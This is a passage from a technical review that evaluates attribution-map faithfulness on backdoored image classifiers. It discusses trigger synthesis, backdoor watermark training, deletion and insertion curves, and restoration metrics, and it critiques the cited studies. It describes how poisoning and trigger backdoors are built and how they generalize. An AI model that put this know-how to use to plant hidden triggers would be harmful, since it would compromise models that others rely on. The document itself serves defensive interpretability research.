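$$L\big(f(\hat{x}), t\big) + \mu\,|M'|$$

where $L$ is the classification loss, which is low when the model confidently gives the target class $t$, and $\mu$ sets the penalty on the size of the mask. They ran this search 1,000 times on each of four models with a white-square trigger.

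Many of the resulting patterns had a much lower loss than the planted square even though they lay far from it, so by this measure they were better triggers. Ya and colleagues count a pattern as effective if its loss is less than 1.5 times the planted trigger's. On the CIFAR-10 model with the corner square, all 1,000 patterns were effective, but only 42% overlapped the square with an IoU above 0.3.

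Ya and colleagues then stamped synthesized patterns, three per dataset, on test images and scored the attribution methods against those patterns. LIME's IoU was between 0.07 and 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.31 and 0.34 on GTSRB, where feature ablation ranked first. They conclude that overlap rankings are unreliable because they depend on which working trigger the experimenter uses.

The rankings do depend on that, but LIME's drop in rank is weak evidence against LIME. It scores whole superpixels, and a solid white square is easy to segment as one, but an optimized pattern may not have a clean outline. The synthesized patterns on the CIFAR-10 model were also larger, averaging about 21 pixels against 9 for the planted square. Scoring maps against these patterns still assumes that the model uses the whole pattern, so if it responds to only part, a map that highlights just that part will again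 score badly.

### Training a model to respond to one trigger

Ya and colleagues' remedy is to train the model so that other patterns fail. They call the result a generalization-limited backdoor watermark, "watermark" because the experimenter plants the backdoor deliberately, as a known mark. In the notation used so far, with $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda_3\, L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), t\big) + \lambda_4 \max_{M',\,\Delta'} -\Big\{L\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}), t\big) + \mu\,|M'|\Big\}$$

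subject to $|M'\cap M| \le \tau\,|M|$. The first term keeps clean images correctly classified and the second makes the planted trigger work. The inner maximization looks for the most dangerous alternative, a small pattern that activates the target class while barely touching the planted trigger. The outer minimization then changes the network so that this alternative stops working. The weights $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$ are both 1. Each round of training goes as follows:

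1. Run the search described above against the current network, from a random start, for 15 passes over the clean data.
2. Check the size. If the mask is more than twice as large as the planted trigger's, raise $\mu$ in proportion and search again. If it is less than 0.6 times as large and works less well than the planted trigger, multiply $\mu$ by 0.618 and search again.
3. Check the strength. If the loss is more than 1.8 times the planted trigger's, discard the pattern and search again. A similar check applies to the loss and size penalty combined.
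4. Check the location. If the mask covers more than 5% of the planted trigger, search again with the planted pixels excluded. For a nine-pixel square, 5% is less than half a pixel, so a surviving pattern lies almost wholly outside it.
5. Train the network for one pass over the data on three versions of each image: the clean image with its true label, the image with the planted trigger and the target label, and the image with the new pattern and its *true* label.

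In step 5, one equation in the paper's appendix gives the new pattern the target label, which would train the network to predict that label when the pattern is present. The pseudocode uses the true label, which the method needs to serve its purpose.

The checks on strength and location seem to matter. A simpler version omits them and penalizes synthesized patterns according to their distance from the planted trigger. It worked on GTSRB, but on CIFAR-10 none of the effective patterns that remained overlapped the planted square enough to count. Ya and colleagues found that most of the patterns it had trained against were too weak to activate the backdoor.

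### How much the training achieved

Ya and colleagues searched each finished model 1,000 times with each of three methods, Neural Cleanse, TABOR and Pixel Backdoor. They counted an effective pattern as showing low generalization if its IoU with the planted square was above 0.3 on CIFAR-10 or 0.18 on GTSRB. The table shows the number of effective patterns and the share that met this standard.

| Search method | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, limited | GTSRB, ordinary backdoor | GTSRB, limited |
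|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 42.2% of 1,000 | 100% of 63 | 87.2% of 1,000 | 100% of 428 |
| TABOR | 18.8% of 1,000 | 83.3% of 12 | 83.4% of 638 | 85.0% of 100 |
| Pixel Backdoor | 10.3% of 1,000 | 100% of 6 | 89.5% of 1,000 | 100% of 86 |

The CIFAR-10 improvement from 42% to 100% is less conclusive than it looks because the two figures come from different searches. Neural Cleanse ran for 10 passes with a size penalty of 0.00008 on the ordinary model. It ran for 3 passes on the limited model, with a penalty of about 0.093, more than 1,000 times as large. Ya and colleagues say they chose the settings that made the search work best in each case. Even so, a shorter search with a heavier penalty could by itself produce fewer effective patterns, and it favours small ones. The average mask size was 6.2 for the limited model and 20.6 for the ordinary one.

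A pattern's size affects how easily it meets the overlap standard. A 21-pixel pattern must cover seven of the nine planted pixels to reach an IoU above 0.3, while a six-pixel pattern needs to cover only four. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from the measurement. The training also seems to have had some effect, since Ya and colleagues found far fewer effective patterns even with settings they had tuned for that model. Measuring that effect would require running the same search on both models.

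The backdoor in the limited GTSRB model still generalized somewhat beyond the planted square. TABOR found patterns that had an IoU of only 0.11 to 0.14 with the square but sent 85–91% of images to the target class, about as many as the square did (90%).

Training the models this way lowered their accuracy on clean images from 91.7% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.6% to 93.9% on GTSRB. Ya and colleagues reply that these models exist only for grading attribution methods, so all that matters is that the planted trigger works. It worked on 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 90.2% of GTSRB images. Their reply is reasonable for a benchmark, but a method that does well on such unusual models may not do equally well on ordinary backdoored ones, and an investigator who receives a suspicious model cannot go back and train it this way.

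The training hardly affected the ranking of attribution methods. LIME came first, occlusion second and feature ablation third on the limited models, the same order as on ordinary backdoored models once the scoring was corrected. Ten people who graded the maps for ten traffic-sign images produced the same ranking. However, graders can see the white square but not which of its pixels the model uses, so their agreement is weak evidence about the effective region.

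### A property of the backdoor or of the classifier?

A pattern may send images to the target class without using the backdoor, because models with no backdoor can have similar weaknesses. A universal adversarial perturbation, for example, is a single fixed change that makes a model misclassify most of the images it is applied to. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models and found 315 "natural backdoors" of this general kind. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, the same share as the white square in the running example, sent 93.8% of 50,000 test images to a single class.

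Ya and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to run the same search on the same network trained on unpoisoned data. If that search also found hundreds of effective patterns, most of those found in the backdoored model would probably have nothing to do with the backdoor. They acknowledge that they treat universal adversarial perturbations and alternative triggers as the same thing, though the two may differ, and say that telling them apart may be impossible. In practice they separate them by a cutoff on the loss. On the limited GTSRB model, patterns that shared no pixels with the planted square sent 57–60% of images to the target class, but Ya and colleagues classed these as adversarial perturbations because their loss was too high. They also compare their training to adversarial training, which makes a model resist such perturbations and tends to lower its accuracy. A drop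 in accuracy like the one on CIFAR-10 would therefore be expected if many of the alternative triggers were ordinary weaknesses of the model.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, tested their method on clean classifiers as well as poisoned ones. Their method first makes the classifier more robust to small perturbations, so that images optimized to fool it contain visible blotches of colour. A person then crops a blotch, or copies its colour, and uses it as a trigger. On one five-class model, the best patch had an 89.2% success rate, compared with 72.6% for the planted trigger, though the two looked quite different. In a user study, participants' patches worked on 97% of images for poisoned classifiers, but the same procedure on clean classifiers gave patches that worked on only 6%.

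So poisoning seems to make a model respond to triggers other than the planted one. But this result does not fully apply to Ya and colleagues' patterns. Hand-cropping coloured patches is a much weaker search than optimizing every pixel, and Tao and colleagues show that strong optimization succeeds on clean models too. Sun and colleagues also placed both the planted trigger and the alternatives at random positions in that model's images, so their result is more about what a trigger can look like than where it can be. Some of Ya and colleagues' 1,000 patterns probably exploit the backdoor, but their experiments cannot show how many.

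This uncertainty has limited bearing on how to judge an attribution map, because the alternative patterns are not in the image under investigation. If an image contains only the planted square, the map need not highlight the opposite corner just because some other pattern there would also have worked. The judgment depends on how much of the square the model needed.

### When part of a trigger is enough

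In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) optimized a mask for each image that keeps as few pixels as possible while leaving the model's output nearly unchanged when random noise replaces the rest. They tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. For the three attacks whose trigger was a small patch or scattered pixels, the mask picked out the key part of the trigger. For the other eight, whose triggers cover the entire image, the masks kept only small, scattered sets of pixels. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network learns the simplest clue that identifies the trigger and ignores the rest of the trigger.

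They then poisoned new training sets with reduced versions of the eight full-image triggers, keeping the trigger only where the mask had marked it (about 40% of the image) and restoring the clean pixels elsewhere. The attacks kept most of their success, and three improved slightly. However, the test images still carried the full triggers, so the experiment shows that a model trained on part of a trigger responds to the whole. To support the claim about effective regions, they would have to show that a model trained on the whole trigger responds to a part. The masks are some evidence of that, since each is in effect a sufficiency test with noise as the fill, but optimizing a mask could also have produced an adversarial pattern of its own. Lian and colleagues tested this more directly in their four-bar experiment, which used pieces of the trigger on models trained on all of it. A single bar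 was usually much weaker than the full trigger.

Backdoors can also be narrower than these results suggest. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) found that an attack with a fixed trigger is fragile when the trigger in the test image differs from the training one in appearance or position. A model might therefore respond to many optimized patterns and still ignore the planted square after someone moves it. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions under which backdoors generalize beyond the training trigger as still "insufficiently understood". *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines the same question for the wording of triggers in language models.

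### Reading a low overlap score

Since the effective region can be smaller than the planted trigger, a map that covers only part of the trigger may be correct. Low overlap is not evidence that a map is unfaithful until someone has measured the necessity and sufficiency of the region it highlights. Coarse maps can also score badly because they lack resolution. For example, the Grad-CAM boxes had a low IoU but a high recovering rate, a measure from Lin and colleagues based on restoring clean pixels.

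To test the map that highlights only the right-hand column of the white square, the tester restores the clean pixels in that column on many triggered images, then copies the triggered column into many clean ones. If the planted output disappears in the first case and appears in the second, the column is an effective region and the low score was misleading. If the column fails either test, the other six pixels may be needed alongside it or may trigger the output without it, as in the two-square example, so the tester should try larger pieces of the square before rejecting the map.

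## Deletion and insertion curves

Testing a region requires deciding where it ends. Deletion and insertion curves avoid this decision by testing a series of regions, from the few highest-scoring pixels up to the full image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced both curves in their present form to compare attribution methods, including its own, which masks an image at random thousands of times and scores each pixel by how high the class score is when that pixel is visible.

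The deletion curve takes five steps:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution score, highest first.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability of the class under study.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels in the ranking to zero, run the model again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until the whole image is black.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

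Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and puts the original pixels back, highest-scoring first, until the image is complete. A good map should have a low area under the deletion curve and a high area under the insertion curve.

For a triggered image $\tilde{x}$ with target class $t$, let $R_a$ be the top-scoring fraction $a$ of the pixels, $p_t$ the model's probability for $t$, and $b$ the blurred copy. The two areas are

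$$\text{Del} = \int_0^1 p_t\big(\tilde{x}[R_a\leftarrow 0]\big)\,da, \qquad \text{Ins} = \int_0^1 p_t\big(b[R_a\leftarrow \tilde{x}]\big)\,da$$

Each point on the deletion curve is a necessity test with a black fill, and each point on the insertion curve is a sufficiency test with $b$ as the host. Unlike those tests, both curves record a probability instead of a label. Because the changes accumulate, the curves can reveal causes that tests of single pieces miss. In the two-square example under the OR rule, deleting square $A$ alone changes nothing, but if a map ranks $A$ and $B$ highest, its deletion curve falls once both are deleted.

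### Why insertion is a weak test of sufficiency

A trigger is dangerous because it overrides other evidence. In the running example, nine white pixels make the model classify a ship as an aeroplane. A blank canvas contains no ship, so a pattern too weak to change the label of a real photograph might still raise the probability of "aeroplane" there. A blurred canvas is a blurred copy of the triggered image, so it still contains the white square as a pale smudge. If the smudge is enough to activate the backdoor, the curve starts high before any pixels are restored.

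Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur for insertion because a constant canvas can create misleading shapes, such as an oval patch of pixels that a classifier might take for a balloon. Blur also gave every method they tested a higher insertion score. They kept a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often work out from the surroundings what a small blurred area contained.

In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) pasted the top 10% of pixels from CIFAR-10 images onto black canvases. A detector flagged 99.99% of these canvases as out-of-distribution, compared with 10.15% of unaltered test images. All ten attribution methods scored similarly on the canvases, so the test could not distinguish good attribution maps from bad ones.

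Insertion can also give better scores to larger regions. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) proves this for masks with values close to 0 or 1, provided that both masks meet its definition of faithfulness and that the class probability keeps rising as the larger mask's extra pixels are inserted. Deletion does not have this bias. If the trigger alone saturates the output, the extra pixels add nothing and the larger region has no advantage. But if the model responds only when some of the surrounding image is also present, a map that marks the trigger and a generous margin will score better on insertion than one that marks only the trigger.

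### Area under the curve for a small trigger

Suppose one map ranks the nine trigger pixels first, and another ranks 42 irrelevant pixels ahead of them. Deleting pixels in ranked order removes the whole trigger once 0.9% of the image is gone under the first map, and 5% under the second. If the probability of "aeroplane" stays at 1 until the last trigger pixel is deleted and then drops to 0, the areas under the deletion curves are about 0.009 and 0.050. The second map requires more than five times as many deletions to remove the trigger, but the areas differ by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

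A difference of 0.04 in deletion area can matter in an average over many images. On ResNet-50, the four methods Petsiuk and colleagues compared had average deletion areas between 0.108 and 0.142, a range of less than 0.04. But other factors can easily produce or hide a difference of this size.

One problem is the long tail of the curve. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) expresses the insertion area as the model's average score over the successive sets of restored pixels, and the deletion area is a similar average. For a nine-pixel trigger, about 99% of the deletion average comes from images in which the trigger is already gone. The model's output for a half-black photograph of a ship depends on the order in which the map removes sea, sky and hull, which has nothing to do with the backdoor. If the tail averages 0.15 for the better map and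 0.10 for the worse one, the worse map gets the lower deletion area, which counts as the better result.

Large steps can completely hide the difference between two maps. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce pixel rankings that score well on the areas under both curves, and approximates the curves during training with a few evenly spaced steps. It found little gain beyond 16 steps. On a 32×32 image, each of 16 steps removes 64 pixels, so the first step would remove the whole trigger under both maps in the example, and their curves would be identical. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses finer steps of 1.8% of the image, which are still twice the size of the trigger. It also criticizes earlier metrics for concentrating on global features, and proposes a different score for small details.

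| Map | Pixels removed at first flip | Area, tail at 0 | Area, 64-pixel steps | Area, tails at 0.15 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger ranked first | 9 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.157 |
| Trigger ranked after 42 other pixels | 51 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.145 |

The second column, the first flip point, is the easiest to interpret. It is the number of pixels removed when the model first stops giving the planted output. A tester can measure it by removing one pixel at a time over the first 10% of the ranking, which takes about 100 runs of the model for a 32×32 image, and then report the median and the share of images that never flipped. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) illustrates a similar defence. The defence removes objects from a photograph one at a time, including a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and the base of a monitor, until it reaches the yellow square that made the model output "tench",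 a kind of fish.

The flip point needs to be compared with that of a random ordering, which depends on how the model uses the trigger. If the backdoor needs all nine pixels, random deletion breaks it after about 103 pixels on average, or 10% of the image. If any one of the nine is enough, random deletion takes about 923 pixels, or 90%. Both figures assume that deleting pixels does no other damage, but it often does. He and colleagues found that deleting a random 20% of the words in one text lowered the model's score by 88%, whereas deleting the 20% ranked highest by either of two attribution methods lowered it by 72%. Random pixel deletion also did better than most methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. He and colleagues call this problem random dominance. An early flip is not evidence for the map if a random ordering flips the label just as early.

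A deletion curve can also be uninformative because it hardly falls. *GRAPE* (2026), which deals with tuberculosis in chest X-rays, reports cases where confidence stayed high along the whole deletion curve, with areas above 0.92. It attributes this to ResNet-50's use of texture across the whole image. A backdoor with a full-image trigger could produce the same flat curve, in which case a high deletion area would not mean that the attribution map was wrong.

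### Deletion and insertion on backdoored medical images

Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks in Medical Image Classification*, applied both curves to backdoored models. They used brain scans from BraTS, which they sorted into slices with and without a tumour, and photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions from ISIC. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for each of three triggers:

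| Trigger | What changes in the image | Planted output | Attack success | Test accuracy | Fill for the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Every black background pixel goes from 0 to 1 | Tumour | 100% | 100% | Black |
| Perlin noise | A fixed, smooth noise pattern shifts pixels by a few places | Tumour | 96% | 97% | Noise |
| Pen mark | The skin already has a doctor's pen mark on it | Malignant | 96% | 95% | White |

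The poisoning rate was 10%. With the pen marks, 335 of the 3,350 images labeled "malignant" were marked, though 294 of those 335 showed benign lesions. The binary trigger also worked on every triggered test image with two other architectures, EfficientNet-B0 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

Nikulins and colleagues tested gradient maps, guided Grad-CAM and input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. They removed or inserted 250 pixels at a time, about 0.5% of a 224×224 image, and plotted the average curve over 25 test images for each trigger. They don't report the areas under the curves or include a curve for a random pixel ordering, so their conclusions rest on the shapes of the curves and on individual heat maps.

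With the binary trigger, the gradient map's deletion curve fell late and its insertion curve rose gradually. Nikulins and colleagues infer that the altered background can activate the backdoor even after parts of it are removed. This is plausible, since an accurate map should produce a late fall when the trigger covers the whole background and any large piece of it is enough. Black is a good fill here because it returns each background pixel to its clean value. In the heat maps they show, only the gradient map revealed the altered background, while Guided Grad-CAM and input × gradient highlighted other areas. One likely reason input × gradient missed the background is that it multiplies the gradient by pixel values, and the trigger's pixel value of 1 is almost black.

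The curves for the Perlin-noise trigger were erratic, which Nikulins and colleagues suggest is because the trigger and the image's normal features occupy the same pixels. This trigger consists of displaced anatomy, so any fill that removes it also removes the anatomy, and the curves cannot separate the two effects.

For the pen marks, they conclude from the deletion curves that all three methods located the trigger. They attribute an abrupt change in these curves to a strong bias towards "malignant", since the model classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence. That bias makes their conclusion doubtful. White was the fill and "malignant" was the planted output, so deletion starts and ends at the target class regardless of the attribution map. Insertion starts from a host that the model already assigns the planted output, so it cannot test sufficiency. The heat maps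 are better evidence than the curves because they highlight the pen marks.

Nikulins and colleagues chose the three fills because they "yielded the best performance", which makes it even harder to compare triggers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that an attribution score is meaningful only relative to assumptions, such as what replaces an absent feature, and that papers should state these assumptions. Deletion and insertion curves depend on such assumptions too, so papers that report the curves should also state them.

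Nikulins and colleagues rate the gradient map as the most stable of the three methods and the best at revealing backdoors. They conclude that attribution methods detect the binary trigger more easily than the other two triggers. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker than for the first, because two of the three methods missed the binary trigger in the heat maps, while all three highlighted the pen marks.

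### Good deletion scores from maps that hardly depend on the model

Neither a good deletion score nor a pass on a single-region test shows that a map reflects how the model reached its output. The clearest evidence of this comes from modified backpropagation methods, which pass a relevance score back through the network, as a gradient calculation does, but with altered rules. These methods include guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

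Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, even though the network no longer worked, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced part of this result to a bug that kept the maps identical when the early layers changed. They still found that guided backpropagation and most of the other modified backpropagation methods they tested, including common versions of LRP, did not respond to changes in the later layers. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those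 for a reference image, was the exception.

Sixt and colleagues explain why this happens for rules that pass back only positive relevance. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\gamma^{\top}$. For any relevance vector $v$ that arrives from the later layers,

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{\top}v)$$

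The term in brackets is a single number, so $v$ affects only the map's scale and sign, and the map's pattern is always $c$. The explained class enters through $v$, so it hardly affects the pattern either. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". In the running example, such a method would produce nearly the same map for "aeroplane" as for "ship".

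Yet these maps do well on occlusion tests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the model's output fell. These measurements are essentially the early part of a deletion curve. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, input × gradient and integrated gradients.

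Binder and colleagues take the conflict as evidence against using weight randomization to rank methods. A map of pure noise scores very well on that test because it never resembles the map from before randomization. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Strongly active features in the lower layers tend to remain influential, and skip connections carry signals around the randomized layers, so an accurate map should keep some of its structure. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect on a map. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets these maps as showing the input information involved in a decision rather than each pixel's importance.

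These objections make the randomization test a poor ranking tool, but the deletion score is still not good evidence about a map. Covering an object's outline usually makes a classifier perform worse, so any method that finds outlines tends to score well. A white square in the corner of a photograph has sharp edges on all sides, so a plain edge detector could rank it near the top and get an excellent deletion area on the backdoored model. The detector would draw the same map for a model without the backdoor.

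### Trend-based tests

He et al. designed three tests that check whether a map changes in step with the model or the input. Two of the tests use backdoors. For their main image experiments, they put a white square in the lower right corner of 5% of the training images. The square was 4×4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 8×8 on Tiny ImageNet.

The evolving-model-with-backdoor test starts with a clean model and trains the backdoor into it, saving a copy every few passes over the data. For each saved model $i$, the tester records the probability $P_i$ of the target class on a stamped image, and the share $s_i$ of the trigger's pixels that fall in the top 10% of the map. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two sequences:

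$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(P, s)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_s}$$

In one example, the gradient map covered more of the trigger as the backdoor grew ($\rho = 0.979$), while LIME's coverage correlated less strongly with the backdoor's growth ($\rho = 0.607$).

The partial-trigger test keeps the backdoored model fixed and stamps between 10% and 100% of the trigger on an image. The map should cover more of the trigger as the target probability rises. In one example, integrated gradients scored 0.948 on this test and the gradient map scored −0.880, so a method can do very well on one test and very badly on the other. The evolving-model test uses copies of a model without a backdoor, saved during training, and checks whether the map changes most when the loss changes most.

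On CIFAR-10, occlusion and a noise-averaged version of integrated gradients had the highest average correlation over the three tests, 0.71 each, followed by integrated gradients with 0.62. LIME did worse as the images became more complex, although it came first in Ya and colleagues' corrected overlap scores. Its settings may account for some of the difference, since He and colleagues found that LIME improved with more superpixels and samples.

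The first test addresses the edge-detector problem because an edge detector produces the same map of a stamped image at every stage of training, so its coverage cannot track the growth of the backdoor. A random map's coverage should not track it either. In the partial-trigger test, however, an edge detector's coverage could rise simply because stamping more of the square adds edges in the corner.

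Correlation also ignores the level of coverage. A map whose coverage rises from 0 to 10% of the trigger in step with the target probability gets a perfect score while missing nine-tenths of the square. He and colleagues assume only that the model learns at least part of the trigger, but their coverage measure counts every planted pixel equally. They describe the test images as in-distribution, which is reasonable for fully stamped images once the backdoor is in the training data, but less so for the partial-trigger test, since no training image contained only a third of the square.

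He and colleagues also tried the tests on a non-backdoor problem. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms. Its accuracy was 90% on the backgrounds alone and 58% on the objects alone, so it relied mainly on the background. The trend tests ranked noise-averaged integrated gradients above the plain version, and its maps did match the background much better (a similarity of 0.81 against 0.25). This is encouraging, but it compares only two methods on one model.

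An investigator with a suspicious finished model usually has no record of its training, so they cannot trace how the original backdoor developed. They could still plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and use the first test to choose an attribution method. They would then need to run separate necessity and sufficiency tests on the region that method highlights in the suspicious image.

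## Putting the clean pixels back

A researcher who planted the trigger doesn't need to choose between grey, black and blurred fills. They still have the photograph from before the stamping, so they can replace the attributed region with the pixels that were originally there. If $S$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the restored image is

$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x}\cdot(1-S) + x\cdot S$$

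Substituting the stamping formula for $\tilde{x}$ gives

$$\hat{x} = (1-M_{\text{left}})\cdot x + M_{\text{left}}\cdot\Delta, \qquad M_{\text{left}} = M\cdot(1-S)$$

The restored image is the clean image stamped with whatever part of the trigger lies outside the region. It is identical to the clean image if the region contains the whole trigger, and to the triggered image if the region misses the trigger entirely.

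Restoring the clean pixels prevents the false pass that a grey patch over the buoy might cause in the two-square photograph. The attacker never altered the buoy, so restoring its pixels leaves the image unchanged and the model must give the same output. The output can change only if the restoration removes some of the trigger.

It also means that a test based on restored images does not penalize extra pixels. A region that contains the white square and half the sea produces exactly the same restored image as one that contains only the square, so the tester has to control or report the region's size separately.

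### Recovering rate and recovering difference

Lin and colleagues measure the effect of restoration in two ways. With $N$ test images, and with $\|\cdot\|_0$ for the number of non-zero values in an image, their definitions are

$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\hat{x}_i) = y_i\big], \qquad \text{RD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_0}{\|x_i\|_0}$$

The recovering rate (RR) is the share of restored images that the model assigns to their true class. This is stricter than the necessity score $N(R)$, which only requires the planted output to stop. If restoring part of the white square changes the label of a ship from "aeroplane" to "bird", the image counts toward $N(R)$ but not toward RR. The recovering difference (RD), where lower is better, is roughly the share of the image that still differs from the clean version because the region missed part of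 the trigger.

Lin and colleagues introduced the recovering rate because they noticed that a backdoored model may not rely on the whole trigger. They trained 36 backdoored VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet models on ImageNet photographs. Half of the models had one target class and a greyscale square trigger, 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger, which differed from the others in texture, colour or shape. For each model, they drew 100 test images and kept those that the model classified correctly when clean and assigned to the target class when stamped with the trigger. For each of seven attribution methods, they then drew a box around the highlighted area and restored the clean pixels inside it.

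The table gives the recovering rate on the single-target models. Each figure averages Lin and colleagues' results for six models, one for each combination of architecture and trigger position.

| Method | 20×20 trigger | 40×40 trigger | 60×60 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
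| Occlusion | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Feature ablation | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

LIME did best on small triggers but not on the largest ones. Occlusion's performance dropped the most, probably because its window has a fixed size. A window much smaller than the trigger leaves most of the trigger visible at every position, and if the visible part is enough to activate the backdoor, the class score barely changes.

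On the multiple-target models, LIME had the best recovering rate in 14 of 18 cases and restored every image in ten of them. However, some of these comparisons seem to rest on only a handful of images that survived the selection. For the VGG-16 model with randomly placed triggers of different shapes, all seven methods have recovering rates that are multiples of a quarter. For the corresponding ResNet-50 model, all seven rates round to multiples of a seventh. Grad-CAM's lead over LIME on that VGG-16 model, 1.00 to 0.75, could therefore come from a single image.

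A low recovering rate does not show that the map highlighted the wrong region. On VGG-16 models with large triggers, the gradient map's boxes missed enough of the trigger that the restored image could still activate the backdoor. Lin and colleagues also show an AlexNet example in which the box covers a small trigger almost perfectly, yet the few remaining trigger pixels keep the model from assigning the restored image to its true class. The pixels inside that box may well have contributed to the activation, but they were not necessary while the others were present, as with square $A$ under the OR rule.

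### Low overlap, full recovery

In the most striking case, the ResNet-50 model with a 20×20 corner trigger, Grad-CAM had an IoU of only 0.16 but a perfect recovering rate. This could happen if the box is small and lies inside the trigger, on the few pixels that the model uses, or if it is much larger than the trigger and contains all of it.

A box inside the trigger with an IoU of 0.16 would cover 64 of the trigger's 400 pixels, an 8×8 square. A box around the trigger with the same IoU would cover 2,500 pixels, a 50×50 square. The small box would be an interesting discovery about the effective region, while the large one would mostly reflect Grad-CAM's coarse resolution.

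The recovering difference can distinguish them because only the small box leaves trigger pixels behind. Lin and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's recovering difference averaged 0.01 on single-target models and 0.001 on multiple-target ones, and say that on ResNet-50 its regions completely covered the trigger. However, even a map that misses the trigger entirely can have a low recovering difference. On a 224×224 image, the usual size for these networks, a 20×20 trigger occupies 0.8% of the pixels, so missing all of it would give a recovering difference of about 0.008.

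So the single-target average of 0.01 is inconclusive by itself. A complete miss would average about 0.037 over the three trigger sizes, so roughly a quarter of the trigger pixels were not restored. That does not fit well with complete coverage in every image, although failures on the largest triggers could account for much of the unrestored area.

The multiple-target figure is more informative. Grad-CAM's IoU averaged 0.22 on the six multiple-target ResNet-50 models. If its boxes had been inside 20×20 triggers, they would have left 78% of each trigger in place, giving a recovering difference of about 0.006, six times the reported average. The gap would be far larger if the triggers were 60×60, as in one of the paper's illustrations. The boxes on these models must therefore have been oversized. The single-target model has the same architecture and a similarly low IoU, so an oversized box very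 probably explains its result too.

On VGG-16 with a 40×40 trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had almost the same IoU, 0.17, but a recovering rate of only 0.13. Lin and colleagues say that the map highlighted a small area inside the trigger. With an IoU of 0.17, that area would cover 272 of the trigger's 1,600 pixels, leaving 1,328 to keep the backdoor active.

| Grad-CAM on corner triggers | IoU | Recovering rate | Implied region |
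|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 20×20 trigger | 0.16 | 1.00 | About 2,500 pixels, containing the trigger |
| VGG-16, 40×40 trigger | 0.17 | 0.13 | About 270 pixels, inside the trigger |

The perfect recovering rate on ResNet-50 is therefore good evidence that the backdoor depended on something in the corner, but not that Grad-CAM found the decisive pixels. About five-sixths of the pixels in a 50×50 box were already clean, so restoring them changed nothing. A map that highlighted the entire image would also have had a recovering rate of 1.00, because the researchers kept only images that the model classified correctly when clean. Its recovering difference would have been zero, the best possible score. Of the three measures, only IoU gets worse when the region is too large.

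### Requiring the true class to return

Yang and colleagues use the same kind of restoration in their benchmark, BackX, but they restore the same share $k$ of the image for every method, starting with the pixels that the method's map for the target class ranks highest. If a map's highest scores are spread over the sea, many of the restored pixels will be there, and more of the trigger will stay in place.

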